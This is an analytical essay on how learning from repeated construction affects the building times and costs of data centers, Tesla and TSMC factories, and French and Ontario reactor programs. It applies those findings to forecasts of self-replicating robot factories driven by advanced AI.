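The tents also save time because they contain less equipment. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* reports that Meta's first five buildings in New Albany took two to three years, and that the company expected its first five tents to take less than one. Data Centre Magazine (2026) adds that the tents have prefabricated power and cooling modules but no backup diesel generators. Four of the first tents were running at the end of August 2026, at least 14 months after work on them began. Most of the time saved over an ordinary building therefore came from a simpler design, which would have made even the first tent faster to build.

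Meta's engineers acknowledge that the tents are more vulnerable to power faults. An ordinary building draws power through two sets of main switches, but a tent has only one. When two substation transformers overheated at one of the company's data centers in September 2023, repairs took three months, but other connections kept the servers running. The same fault at a tent would cut off all 30 megawatts, enough to take down the region the tent belongs to.

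Leaving out backup equipment also limits where an owner can repeat a design. Microsoft chose its Atlanta site for its dependable grid supply. Converge Digest's *Microsoft details network silicon and data center architecture* reports that the company expects the site to have power 99.99 percent of the time for what 99.9 percent availability usually costs, because it can do without many generators. A copy in a region with a weaker grid would need those generators, along with the space, fuel tanks and permits for them.

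### Chips change faster than buildings

Cooling makes a data center unusually sensitive to changes in the machines it holds. The heat that a stream of air or water can remove is:

Q = ρ × c × V × ΔT

The heat removed per second is Q = ρcVΔT, where ρ is the density of the air or water, c the heat it absorbs per kilogram and degree, V its volume flow and ΔT its temperature rise. With a rise of 15°C, a rack that draws 10 kilowatts needs about 0.6 cubic meters of air a second. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) gives 132 kilowatts for a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. With the same temperature rise, that rack would need 7.3 cubic meters of air a second, but only about two liters of water a second. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack.

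The new racks also need a different layout. A building with 30 megawatts for servers can supply 3,000 racks of 10 kilowatts but only 227 of 132 kilowatts. Most of its floor would be empty, and its power cables and cooling would be in the wrong places. This is hard to correct later. *Data Center Life Cycle Co-Design Optimization* (2026) points out that changing the number of cooling loops, pumps and main pipes is expensive and disruptive.

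Meta's existing data centers have no pipes to bring cooling liquid to the racks. For each pair of Blackwell racks, which together draw about 140 kilowatts, the company installed four more racks just to cool them. An exact copy of the old building would have needed the same extra racks.

By then Meta had replaced its template once. In late 2022 it canceled several data centers, some of which already had workers on site. Data Center Frontier's *Meta Rethinks its Data Center Design for an AI-Powered Future* reports that Meta stopped an expansion in Odense, Denmark, that would have added the campus's fourth and fifth buildings. Crews there would therefore not use anything they had learned from the first three buildings on a fourth. Elsewhere, Meta planned to finish the buildings under construction but pause later phases until they could follow the new design.

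In DCD's *How Meta redesigned its data centers for the AI era*, Alan Duong, Meta's head of data-center engineering, said the new design would cost 31 percent less and take half as long to build. Meta had not yet built one, and the projected savings came from removing switchgear and other equipment, not from practice. Facebook, as Meta was then called, had also aimed to halve the usual schedule by using prefabricated parts for its second building in Luleå, Sweden, according to BD+C's *Facebook's prefab data center concept aims to slash construction time in half*. A company that expects a new design to halve construction time has little reason to repeat an old one that might save a few percent.

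Duong wanted Meta's 2023 design to last at least 15 years without major changes. He expected a row of racks to draw at most 400 to 500 kilowatts, eight or nine times as much as before. That is enough power for only three of the 132-kilowatt racks that Nvidia was delivering less than two years later.

Microsoft changed its Wisconsin plan even faster. Epoch AI estimates that the first building there started running in April 2026. By May, crews had regraded the land for the next phase to suit a new design with nine buildings. Epoch AI's power figures imply about 170 megawatts for each of the nine, compared with 369 for the first building. The second building, whose shell was almost finished, may therefore be the last of the original size on that campus.

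If a template lasts three years and a building takes 17 months, a builder who waits for each one to finish can complete only two before the design changes. Only the second building could then use everything learned from the first. Operators build many copies in that time only by starting new ones before the earlier ones are finished.

Some engineers would rather standardize the connections than the building. Ranganathan and Vahdat of Google write in *Agile AI architectures* that each generation of AI hardware brings new power, cooling, rack and network requirements, and that new generations are arriving faster. They want modules with agreed interfaces, so that an operator can change the racks without redesigning the power supply, and can leave some decisions until late in construction. McNerney's model of linked components supports this approach, because a design improves faster when one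 part can change without affecting the others. The drawback is the cost of pipes and cables large enough for machines that don't exist yet. Duong admitted that flexibility made Meta's design somewhat more expensive.

Microsoft says its Fairwater sites show that it can upgrade its infrastructure as Nvidia's chips change. This is plausible for a building that already has liquid cooling, because raising rack power from 130 kilowatts to 200 is easier than raising it from 10 to 130. But *Integrated Design Principles*, from ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, expects one-megawatt racks before long and warns that chips, cooling and power systems are changing faster than the usual design cycle.

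### Tesla's factories

Carmakers don't have to adapt their factories to a new chip every year or two, so Tesla had a better chance of building the same plant again. The dates below come from the company's announcements, but construction began in stages, and the start dates for the second Shanghai line and the Berlin plant are approximate.

| Plant | Start of construction | First deliveries | Months |
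|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, Model 3 | Jan 2019 | Dec 2019 | 12 |
| Shanghai, Model Y | Early 2020 | Jan 2021 | About 12 |
| Grünheide, near Berlin, Model Y | Mid-2020 | Mar 2022 | About 21 |
| Austin, Texas, Model Y | Jul 2020 | Apr 2022 | 21 |

The Shanghai plant used a simplified line to make a car that Tesla had been building in California since 2017. Tesla said in October 2019 that Shanghai had cost about 65 percent less per unit of annual capacity than its American production system for the same car. Tesla's figure reflects both the better line and cheaper Chinese labor and construction.

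The earlier plant seems to have helped ramp-up more directly. By the start of 2020, a few months after trial production began, Tesla said Shanghai could make more than 3,000 cars a week. In California, Tesla had taken about ten months from the first deliveries to reach that rate. The Chinese engineers were building a car after most of its early faults had been corrected. At first, though, they also used battery packs from Tesla's American factory, where making the packs had been one of the worst problems.

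Tesla's factories in Grünheide and Austin started with the Model Y, which Tesla was already making in California and would soon make in Shanghai, yet they took almost twice as long as either Shanghai line. In Germany, Tesla built under provisional permits and received final approval only in March 2022, eight months after it had once planned to open the factory. Austin had no comparable wait for a permit. It built its first cars in late 2021, about 17 months after work started, then waited for certification before delivering them.

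Tesla repeated the car's general design but also changed both factories, which added some of the problems of a first plant. Grünheide got a new type of paint shop, while Austin started with larger battery cells that Tesla made itself, in a pack that formed part of the car's structure. Grünheide reached 3,000 cars a week in December 2022, nine months after its first delivery and only about a month faster than California had with the Model 3. In mid-2022 Elon Musk said both new plants were losing billions of dollars, partly because Austin couldn't get enough of the new cells.

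The best way to control for differences between countries is to compare plants in the same city. Tesla's two car lines in Shanghai each took about a year to build, and the second was not noticeably faster. The pandemic disrupted work on the second line, which may have hidden a gain from repetition.

In May 2024 Tesla started building another factory in Shanghai, to make Megapacks, large batteries that store electricity for power grids. Production began nine months later, in February 2025. It was Tesla's second Megapack plant, after one in Lathrop, California, that had been making them since 2022. Tesla planned for each plant to produce 10,000 units, or 40 gigawatt-hours, a year.

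The Megapack factory took nine months and the car factory twelve, but a Megapack factory is also simpler, with no body presses or large paint shop. A comparison with Lathrop is also of limited use, because Tesla fitted that production line into an existing warehouse. Tesla announced the Lathrop plant in September 2021 and was increasing production there about a year later. The Shanghai builders put up a new factory in less time, which could reflect the process already worked out at Lathrop, Shanghai's fast contractors or both.

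Tesla says Lathrop took about two years to reach its planned production rate, so a faster ramp-up in Shanghai could matter more than saving a few months of construction. In September 2025 Tesla announced that its next plant, near Houston, would make a new model, the Megapack 3, from late 2026, so that plant will not simply be a third copy.

### TSMC's phases in Tainan

When TSMC expands a factory in Taiwan, the site, owner and country stay the same. At Fab 18 in Tainan, it planned eight phases, each with 58,000 square meters of clean room and large enough to count as a factory of its own. The first three were for 5-nanometer chips and later ones for 3-nanometer chips.

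When TSMC broke ground in January 2018, it published a schedule for the first three.

| Phase | Construction start | Planned volume production |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jan 2018 | Early 2020 |
| 2 | Third quarter of 2018 | 2020 |
| 3 | Third quarter of 2019 | 2021 |

The first phase took about 27 months to reach volume production. The plan gives only a calendar year for the other two phases, so phase 3 could have taken from 15 months to more than two years. TSMC started phase 2 before the first building was complete, so its crews could reuse the drawings and construction methods but not the experience of running the plant.

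The later phases don show no reduction in the time to production. In November 2020, TSMC celebrated raising the steel frame of its first 3-nanometer building there, and in December 2022 it announced volume production. Those 25 months exclude the foundations, so the whole job took about as long as phase 1 or longer. The 3-nanometer process needed more steps and more development time, and TSMC had no reason to finish the building long before the process was ready.

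An older factory supports this explanation. TSMC began work on Fab 15 in Taichung in July 2010 and planned to start volume production in early 2012, about 20 months later. Fab 18 took seven months longer, even though TSMC had eight more years of experience when it started that plant. The newer chips required more machines, including extreme ultraviolet tools, which TSMC had not installed in such numbers before. The builders may well have become faster at pouring floors and fitting pipes, but they had more to install with each new process.

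## What happens to learning when plants are built at the same time

TSMC started the second phase of its Tainan factory before the first was complete, and Crusoe began six buildings in Abilene before its first two were running. Both wanted output soon, so neither waited to learn from a finished building.

A lesson from one plant helps another only if it arrives before the decision or task it would change. A better pipe layout is useful if the engineers haven't yet issued the drawings, and a better pump if the owner hasn't ordered the old one. A quicker way to lift a steel frame can still help a plant under construction if its crew hasn't lifted the frame yet. When an owner starts many plants on the same day, the crews reach each task together, so none can warn the others of problems.

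### Sixty-four plants

Suppose an owner wants 64 copies of the plant in the earlier example, which takes 36 months the first time and has a learning rate of 10 percent. Each plant can use only the experience of plants already finished when it starts. Wright's formula then becomes:

T = 36 × (F + 1)^(−0.152)

F is the number of finished plants. The table assumes that the owner starts each group when the previous one is complete.

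| How the owner starts the plants | Months for the last plant | Average months per plant | Months for the whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 together | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| One pilot, then 63 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 68 |
| Four groups of 16 | 19.9 | 25.1 | 100 |
| Groups of 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 197 |
| One at a time | 19.1 | 22.3 | 1,430 |

An owner with unlimited money and crews gets all the plants soonest by starting them together. Any plant that waits for a finished one can't start until month 36, when the others would already be running. By the time the doubling groups are complete, 64 plants started together would have run for more than 13 years and produced about seven times as much as the plants built in doubling groups.

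Learning still reduces the total construction time across all the plants, from 2,304 months if they start together to about 1,500 in doubling groups. If cost falls in proportion to that total, the slower program of doubling groups is about a third cheaper.

Learning can also shorten the whole program when crews are scarce. If the owner has enough workers for only 16 plants at a time, four groups built one after another would take 144 months without learning and 100 with it. The 100-month figure is probably too low, because the formula counts each plant in a group as a separate chance to learn, while in practice many of the crews would run into the same problem in the same month.

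The best schedule also depends on when learning stops. If there are no further gains after the eighth plant, the best schedule is to finish eight plants in groups of 1, 1, 2 and 4, then start the other 56 together. The program would take 153 months, and the last plants would each take 26.2 months.

### Starting before the last plant is finished

In practice, crews can pass on lessons before a plant is complete. Suppose construction has six stages of equal length, and the crews on each stage learn from every earlier plant that has finished that stage. Each stage takes six months at the pilot and 5.4 months at the second plant.

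Starting the second plant six months after the pilot would be too soon. Its crews would be ready for the second stage at month 11.4, but the pilot's crews would not finish that stage until month 12. Because the second plant is faster, it would keep gaining on the pilot. With a nine-month delay, it would reach the last stage at month 36, just as the pilot finishes, and be complete at month 41.4.

If the other 63 plants all start nine months after the pilot, the program takes 41 months instead of 68. The doubling groups take about 63 months instead of 197, though each plant takes just as long to build. Staggered starts can therefore remove most of the conflict between learning and speed, if lessons reach the other plants immediately and apply only to the stage of construction where they arose.

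Those conditions are hard to meet. In the doubling program, 62 plants would be under construction at once around month 42, so the owner would need almost as many workers as if all 64 had started together. Each group would be twice as large as the last, so at least half the crews would be new to the work and would depend on what others told them.

Final tests can also reveal mistakes made in earlier stages. When the pilot finishes, 32 plants have already started, and correcting a badly placed pipe in any of them may mean cutting into finished work. If the owner orders major equipment a year before construction, it will have ordered the equipment for all 64 plants by then.

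France got a large reactor fleet quickly because EDF built many plants at once, even though its 900-megawatt reactors did not get faster to build. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, EDF commissioned 54 reactors in 15 years, including eight in 1981. At five or six years per reactor, it must have had about 20 under construction at a time.

The agency points out that building reactors in pairs also lets a manager move workers to the second reactor when the first is delayed, or take a spare part from the second to keep the first on schedule. In Korea, though, the second reactor of most pairs took longer to build than the first.

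### EDF's six EPR2 reactors

EDF and Ontario Power Generation (OPG), a utility owned by the province, both plan to learn from a first reactor and build later ones with some overlap. EDF gives a single cost for its six reactors. OPG's figures include interest, inflation and contingency, so they can't be compared directly with EDF's.

| Reactor | Official cost estimate | Planned start of operation |
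|---|---|---|
| EPR2, first at Penly | Part of 72.8 billion euros (2020 prices) for six | 2038 |
| EPR2, other five | Part of the same total | At intervals of 12 to 18 months |
| Darlington 1 | 6.1 billion Canadian dollars, plus 1.6 billion for shared works | October 2030, now expected later |
| Darlington 2 and 3 | 9.1 billion together, by subtraction | Mid-2030s |
| Darlington 4 | 4.1 billion | Mid-2030s |

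The EPR2 is EDF's redesign of the EPR, intended to be easier to build. World Nuclear News' *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, auditor warns* (2026) reports that EDF plans a pair of reactors at each of Penly, Gravelines and Bugey, with Penly as the pilot. According to the French article *72,8 milliards d'euros : le pacte industriel* (2026), the reactors are spaced out so that builders can carry lessons from site to site and the industry doesn't run out of skilled workers.

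EDF expects construction to take 105 months for the first reactor and 90 for the last, according to Greenpeace's *The cost of new era nuclear* (2024). At EDF's intervals of 12 to 18 months between reactors, work on the sixth would have to start by about the time the first enters service. Later crews could learn from the concrete and pipework at Penly, but EDF would have started building nearly all the reactors before operating the first.

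The planned times imply a learning rate of about 6 percent, roughly twice the rate for the first units of Korea's pairs. Greenpeace, which opposes nuclear power, calls the schedule unrealistic because the EPRs now in service took 156 months on average to build. That average includes Olkiluoto and Flamanville, where construction began with unfinished designs, so it may overstate how long a redesigned reactor would take. But the EPR2 is also new, and 105 months is about as long as it took to build the Taishan reactors, which were finished much faster than those two.

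EDF's budget reportedly assumes that the last of six reactors will cost 30 percent less than the first, or about 13 percent less with each doubling of the number built. If costs fell along a smooth curve, the first would cost about 15 billion euros and the sixth 10.5 billion. If all six cost as much as the first, the total would be 90 billion, so about 17 billion in savings depends on this assumption.

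Vie publique's *Travaux relatifs au nouveau nucléaire* (2022), a French government report, estimated that the six reactors would cost 51.7 billion euros, and a pessimistic scenario added only 4.6 billion. The report also warned that the costs of the second and third pairs would depend heavily on how the first pair went. The current estimate is already 41 percent above the original one in the same prices, although EDF has not poured the first reactor's concrete. In November 2026 France's audit office put the program at 84 billion euros in 2025 prices, a figure that also reflects inflation.

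EDF is preparing later sites well before Penly can provide many lessons. In August 2026 the government allowed it to start site preparation at Gravelines, according to World Nuclear News' *Second EPR site authorised for site preparations* (2026). Published dates for the first concrete at Penly range from 2027 to 2029. Deye's *EDF : le programme nucléaire des EPR2 sur la bonne voie* (2026) reported in October that a review of the program's readiness had found it on track. EDF planned to make its final investment decision by the end of the year, but in November France and the European Commission still had not agreed on state aid, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Nouveaux réacteurs nucléaires EPR*.

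### Ontario's four small reactors

At Darlington, OPG is building the first of four BWRX-300s, 300-megawatt reactors designed by GE Vernova Hitachi. It planned to finish one, apply the lessons, and then build the other three with overlapping schedules. World Nuclear News' *Canada's first SMR project* gives OPG's estimates, in which the fourth reactor costs a third less than the first, even when the cost of shared works is excluded.

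That is equivalent to a learning rate of about 18 percent, more than twice the 8 percent that follows from Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's estimates for French and American reactors. Some of the saving doesn't depend on learning, because the later reactors won't need all the design work repeated and may need less contingency. OPG's *Darlington New Nuclear Program Overview* (2025) also rates the estimates for the later reactors as Class 4, a less detailed standard than the Class 3 estimate for the first.

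OPG bases its plan on its refurbishment of four older reactors at the neighboring Darlington station. The second refurbishment took 250 fewer days than the first, and OPG finished the last in March 2026, ahead of schedule and under budget. This is good evidence that an owner can learn by repeating work on one site. But the refurbishment crews worked on existing reactors, while the BWRX-300's designers are still finishing the drawings.

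In December 2025, OPG told Ontario's energy regulator that its planning supported a "high confidence cost and schedule estimate" for the first reactor. Less than a year later, it said the reactor would miss its 2030 date and its budget. World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026) reports that OPG blamed the designer, GE Vernova Hitachi, for unfinished engineering that was affecting construction and suppliers. GE Vernova Hitachi replied that procurement, construction, inflation and geopolitical risks had also contributed. OPG expects to complete most of its new assessment by mid-2027.

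The delay gives OPG the same choice as in the 64-plant example. It can wait for the first reactor and delay the others, or keep their mid-2030s dates and start them with fewer lessons from the first. By December 2025 it had released 521 million Canadian dollars for planning and early procurement on the later three, so it has probably settled on some of their equipment.

Other buyers aren't waiting for the first BWRX-300 to be finished either. The Vanguard USA's *OPG* (2026) reports that American regulators approved construction of one at Clinch River in Tennessee in September 2026, and that a developer has begun the licensing process for another in Texas. Keefer (2026), in *OPG Acknowledges the West's First SMR Is Behind Schedule*, argues that such projects further strain GE Vernova Hitachi's engineers. This is a commentator's inference, but the same engineers can't finish the original design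 and adapt it for new customers at the same time. GE Vernova Hitachi claims that later reactors will take only 24 to 36 months to build, but it can't test that figure until it has completed some of them.

### Where the assumed savings come from

Planners often base their expected savings on general studies of reactor costs. In its 2020 report, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency estimates that the second reactor of a pair costs about 15 percent less than the first, and that a second pair saves a further 5 percent. Both figures combine several kinds of savings, including those from shared roads, cooling-water works and buildings. The 15 percent figure comes from the agency's 2000 report, which predates every reactor in the EPR and AP1000 programs.

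The agency also concludes that an owner must build more than six reactors to get the full series effect, the total saving from building several plants of one design. It supports this with construction times from Korea and France. The Korean figures, which don't match the IAEA's dates, compare only a first pair of reactors with a second, so they can't show what happens after six.

The agency says that EDF delivered France's last 900-megawatt reactors in less than 60 months. But in Grubler's figures, the average construction time rose slightly from each 900-megawatt series to the next, and a few fast reactors at the end don't establish a trend. Neither country's record shows a turning point at six, so that number is better treated as a judgment.

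The evidence on cost is somewhat stronger. The agency uses audited French costs, which fell by 6 to 23 percent between the first and last pairs of a series. It also cites the study by Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, but Michel Berthélemy was one of the two people who prepared the agency's report, so its support for the study isn't independent.

In the agency's most striking example, Barakah, it reports that costs fell by more than 50 percent between the first and fourth reactors. Its source is a 2019 presentation, given before any of the four had started up, so the figure can't be based on final costs. The fourth reactor ended up taking longer to build than the first.

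An owner who builds every plant at once can still keep some of the series effect. The agency separates a "programme effect", the sharing of design studies, qualification and tests, from a "productivity effect" among suppliers. The same studies can serve 64 plants whether or not construction overlaps. A pump maker with a firm order for 64 sets can also invest in better tools, although delivering them all at once might require so many extra tools and workers that the price rises. If a study combines these savings into one learning rate, a simultaneous program will lose only part of it, but a planner can't tell from the combined rate which part.

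### A fault in every copy

Building many plants together also lets a design fault spread before anyone finds it. The faulty coolant pumps, for example, delayed all four Chinese AP1000s.

The French government's 2022 report warned of the same risk in an operating fleet. Because the reactors are so alike, a "generic defect" could force EDF or the regulator to act on many of them at once.

EDF was dealing with such a defect when the report came out. In late 2021 it found cracks near welds in emergency cooling pipes at Civaux 1, one of its four N4 reactors. It shut the other three as well, and later found similar cracks in the P'4 series. EDF attributed the problem mainly to the pipes' layout, which exposed them to stress from uneven water temperatures. The older 900-megawatt reactors, with a different layout, were much less affected.

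Civaux 1 was off the grid for about 17 months, from August 2021 to January 2023, including time for a planned inspection. EDF needed so many specialized welders for the repairs that it brought some from North America. The repairs, along with maintenance postponed during the pandemic, helped reduce EDF's French nuclear output from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022.

The shortage of welders matters for any large series, because the time to repair a fleet depends on how many plants crews can work on at once. Suppose all 64 plants in the example finish together in month 36 and then each need a 12-month repair. With enough crews for every plant, all are running by month 48. If there are crews for only eight plants at a time, the last one isn't ready until month 132. By comparison, an owner who built one pilot, spent a year correcting the design and then started the other 63 would finish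 in month 80.

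## What this implies for automated factories that build more factories

The 64 plants in the earlier example do not help build one another, so their owner has to find every welder and crane elsewhere. If the plants made robots that could build and run more plants, each finished plant would add to the supply of builders. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that this loop could make industry grow far faster than it ever has, and that learning would speed it up further. Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, published the argument as a rough research note for discussion.

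### The case for ever shorter doublings

The argument is that if AI can control robots as skillfully as people control their own bodies, machines could do all the physical work in the economy, including making more machines. A network of factories, rather than any single robot, would do the copying by making the parts, the tools that make the parts, and the buildings that house them. With no shortage of workers to limit growth, the stock of robots and factories would double at regular intervals.

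Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. In 2022 American manufacturers produced value equal to about half their physical capital. If they had made nothing but new capital, the stock would have doubled in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The second estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs 100,000 dollars and does 240,000 dollars' worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But that price covers only a share of an existing factory, and doubling the number of robots every five months would require building new factories within weeks. After allowing for this and for cheap AI engineering, they again get about a year. Elsewhere in the note they give "a few years", so even the starting point is uncertain.

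Both estimates also assume that owners reinvest everything. One author conceded this in the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, noting that people now consume about 80 percent of output. If they kept doing so, each doubling would take five times as long.

Learning then shortens the later doublings. If the cost of making a robot halves, the same stock of robots can make twice as many in the same time, and the growth rate doubles. The acceleration therefore depends on how many times production must double before cost halves. Davidson and Hadshar collected the figures in the middle column below, and the learning rates are calculated from them.

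| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve cost | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical industries | 1–10 | 7–50 percent |
| Hardware industries | 1–2.5 | 24–50 percent |
| Energy industries | 2–10 | 7–29 percent |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29 percent |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29 percent |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21 percent |
| Robots | 1 | 50 percent |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97 percent |

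The first four rows come from Nagy and colleagues. The figures for agriculture, the whole economy and chips come from a study that measures total research spending instead of units produced. Applying them to robots assumes that robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does. The investment firm ARK Invest supplied the figure for robots but not the data behind it.

Davidson and Hadshar treat chips as an outlier and conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubles, which implies a learning rate of 13 to 50 percent. They add that factories, machines or infrastructure may have a less favorable learning curve than robots. If one of these has no substitute, it could hold back everything else.

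In 2026 Davidson returned to the subject with his colleague Will MacAskill in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* They discussed the case for weekly doublings, the limits natural resources might set, and why they think the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

### From cheaper factories to faster growth

Past construction suggests that each doubling of experience with a factory design may bring only modest savings in cost and time. Reactor costs in France and the United States fell by about 8 percent with each doubling of a firm's experience with a model, a rate at which cost halves after about eight doublings. Construction times for the first units of Korea's reactor pairs suggest a fall of about 3 percent per doubling, so halving the time would take about 23 doublings. Reactors are a hard case, but even at the well-run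 housing sites of the 1960s, labor hours fell by only 8 to 13 percent per doubling.

Suppose robots and factories each make up half the cost of expansion, and robots get 50 percent cheaper with each doubling while factories get 8 percent cheaper. After three doublings, the total cost has fallen by 55 percent, but factories account for 86 percent of what remains. The seventh doubling therefore lowers the total by only about 9 percent. Asher found the same pattern in airframe production.

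Industry-wide learning curves also include gains from new designs. A solar cell made today is very different from one made in 1980, whereas a factory that copies itself exactly can only get better at making the same thing. To follow the industry's curve, its owner would have to keep changing the design, losing some know-how each time.

Even if factories became cheaper at the assumed rate, they might not be built any faster. In the reactor study, experience lowered costs without measurably shortening construction. On the identical buildings in Kiev, construction time fell but the amount of labor hardly changed. Davidson and Hadshar infer faster growth directly from lower cost, which holds only if new factories start operating soon after they are ordered.

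Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, shows what a delay does in the third part of his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Suppose each plant produces enough to make *a* new plants a year, and each new plant takes L years to enter service. The growth rate g is then:

g = a × e^(−g × L)

The last term appears because plants finishing today were started when the stock was smaller. The table starts at a = 1 and halves the cost of a plant four times, doubling a each time.

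| Cost of a plant | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 14.7 months |
| 1/2 | 4.2 months | 9.8 months |
| 1/4 | 2.1 months | 6.9 months |
| 1/8 | 1.0 month | 5.2 months |
| 1/16 | 0.5 months | 4.1 months |

Cutting the cost of a plant to a sixteenth makes the stock of plants grow 16 times as fast if construction is instant, but less than four times as fast if it takes a year. Further savings help less and less, because growth is then limited mostly by the wait for plants already under construction.

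A delay does much less harm to growth that isn't accelerating. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder used American data on what 398 sectors buy from one another to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself. With factories running around the clock and owners reinvesting everything, it would double in about 10.5 months if new capital entered service at once, and in about 17 months if structures took two years to become useful. Because builders commit materials gradually, he counts the delay as roughly half the construction time, so a two-year delay corresponds to factories that take four years to build.

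Binder's calculation includes no learning. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that machines able to replicate themselves would raise growth dramatically even if nobody automated research. The case for fast growth therefore depends on whether machines can replace workers. Poor learning rates on building sites do little to weaken that case, and count mainly against the claim that each doubling would take less time than the last.

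### A finite date or steady doubling

In the simplest version of this process, each factory builds one copy of itself, and then both build another. The stock doubles once per construction time, if that includes the ramp-up a new factory needs before it can build anything. If the first doubling takes T and each later one takes a fixed fraction r of the one before, the total time is:

T + T × r + T × r² + … = T / (1 − r)

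Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so the stock becomes infinite at a definite date. The time until then is the first doubling time divided by the learning rate, 1 − r. With a first doubling of 36 months and r = 0.9, it is 360 months, or 30 years. If cost and time both halve every three doublings, r is about 0.794 and the time is 14.5 years. At Korea's learning rate of 3 percent, it is a century.

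Growth of this kind has a smooth form too:

dK/dt = c × K^(1 + b)

K is the stock, c sets the initial pace and b is the exponent in Wright's formula. When b is zero, the stock grows exponentially but always stays finite. If b is positive, the stock becomes infinite in a finite time.

No physical quantity can become infinite, so the assumption of constant learning must fail before that date. The table shows how much the outcome depends on when it fails. In the last two rows, building a factory and getting it working is assumed to take at least 18 months.

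| Assumption | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings | Infinite stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 36 months | 30.0 years | 60.0 years | Never |
| 10 percent faster each time | 13.9 months | 19.5 years | 26.4 years | 30.0 years |
| Time halves every three doublings | 4.5 months | 13.1 years | 14.4 years | 14.5 years |
| 10 percent faster, floor of 18 months | 18 months | 20.2 years | 35.2 years | Never |
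| Halves every three, floor of 18 months | 18 months | 17.8 years | 32.8 years | Never |

Once the doubling time reaches its floor of 18 months, growth is exponential again. At a learning rate of 10 percent, the floor adds about seven months to the first ten doublings but almost nine years to the first twenty, so its effect might be hard to notice while the first thousand factories are being built.

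Even with a minimum construction time, growth can be somewhat faster if each factory can start several copies at once. The stock of factories can then double in less time than a factory takes to build, as in the lower rows of the cost table. Growth can also keep accelerating while costs keep falling. But the stock can't become infinite on any date, because the factories finished that day were all started earlier by a finite stock.

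Davidson and Hadshar estimate that sunlight could power at most about 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as had been built by 2025, or 30 doublings. On their median curve, the stock would by then double every few hours. They suggest that a minimum doubling time of days or weeks is more reasonable, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. One of them later accepted in the comments that machines might double faster or slower than animals.

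With a first doubling of one year and their median curve, all 30 doublings would take less than five years. If no doubling could take less than six months, they would take 16 years. Six months would be quick for most factories and data centers built so far. The longest series of large plants, China's coal units, covers only about a third of the 30 doublings, so no existing record of large plants can show the minimum doubling time.

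### Twenty very large factories

Before robots can build robots in large numbers, people have to build the first factories. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask how fast ordinary engineers and workers could increase production from the roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

A new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, and one estimate is that 6 to 9 months is possible if cost is not a constraint. The main example behind that estimate is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which began trial production within eight months. The same source gives an estimate of at least two years for a new factory in most Western countries, although a car plant there could be converted in 6 to 10 months.

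To make 10 million humanoids a year, companies would need about 10 million square meters of factory space, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. The estimate of floor space is based on RoboFab, a factory where the American company Agility plans to make 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière cautiously assume 6,000, and car factories make about as many vehicles per square meter. But RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. At that rate, 10 million would take at least 12 times as much space, so the estimate depends on an increase in production that hasn't happened yet.

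Going from one factory to 20 takes only a little more than four doublings. At a learning rate of 10 percent per doubling, the last factory would take 37 percent less time to build than the first, but only if its builders could wait to learn from the other 19. Companies racing to meet demand would probably start many of them at the same time.

Parts could also run short. Every humanoid needs dozens of reducers, the precision gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the world's entire current output of reducers, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière expect gearbox makers to expand and consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030 if the surge in demand comes at the end of 2027.

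They mostly set aside robots that build robots, because they expect these to shorten the schedule only after the first few waves, once companies have put many capable robots to work. Their report therefore doesn't contradict Forethought's forecast, but it shows that several years of ordinary factory building would probably come first. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also expects a slow start. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, even with heavy investment in expansion.

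### What automated builders could do better

Automated builders would avoid some of the failures that slow human crews, most clearly in passing on know-how. In the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder notes that once an AI has learned a skill, its owner can copy it to as many machines as needed. Pizza stores with different owners shared almost no know-how, and construction crews often fix a fault without telling anyone. Robots could record every such repair and send the details to all other sites the same day.

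Sharing construction experience between companies would have a useful but limited benefit. In the earlier example of a company that starts after another has built eight plants, absorbing all of the other company's experience instead of 30 percent shortens construction of the first plant by only 14 percent, and this gain occurs only once. Sharing also does little for plants built at the same time, and when the number of factories doubles with each generation, half of them always belong to the latest generation.

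Commenters on *The Industrial Explosion* disagreed with one author about whether a more capable AI would gain more than this. One commenter expected it to need fewer doublings to halve costs, because it would need fewer experiments. The author replied that an AI that learned ten times as much from each robot would reach the same point with a tenth as many robots, after which costs would fall at the same rate per doubling as before. On that view, at a learning rate of 10 percent, construction time would get a one-time cut of about 30 percent. Nobody has data to settle this, but the difference is large, because a steeper curve brings the date of infinite growth proportionally closer.

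Robots also wouldn't leave between projects or forget their skills. If human builders forget as fast as Lockheed seems to have done, this could matter a great deal to an owner who builds plants years apart, but less in a program that builds continuously. New robots may still need to relearn some tasks, as chip makers did when experience with one generation of memory chip often didn't help with the next.

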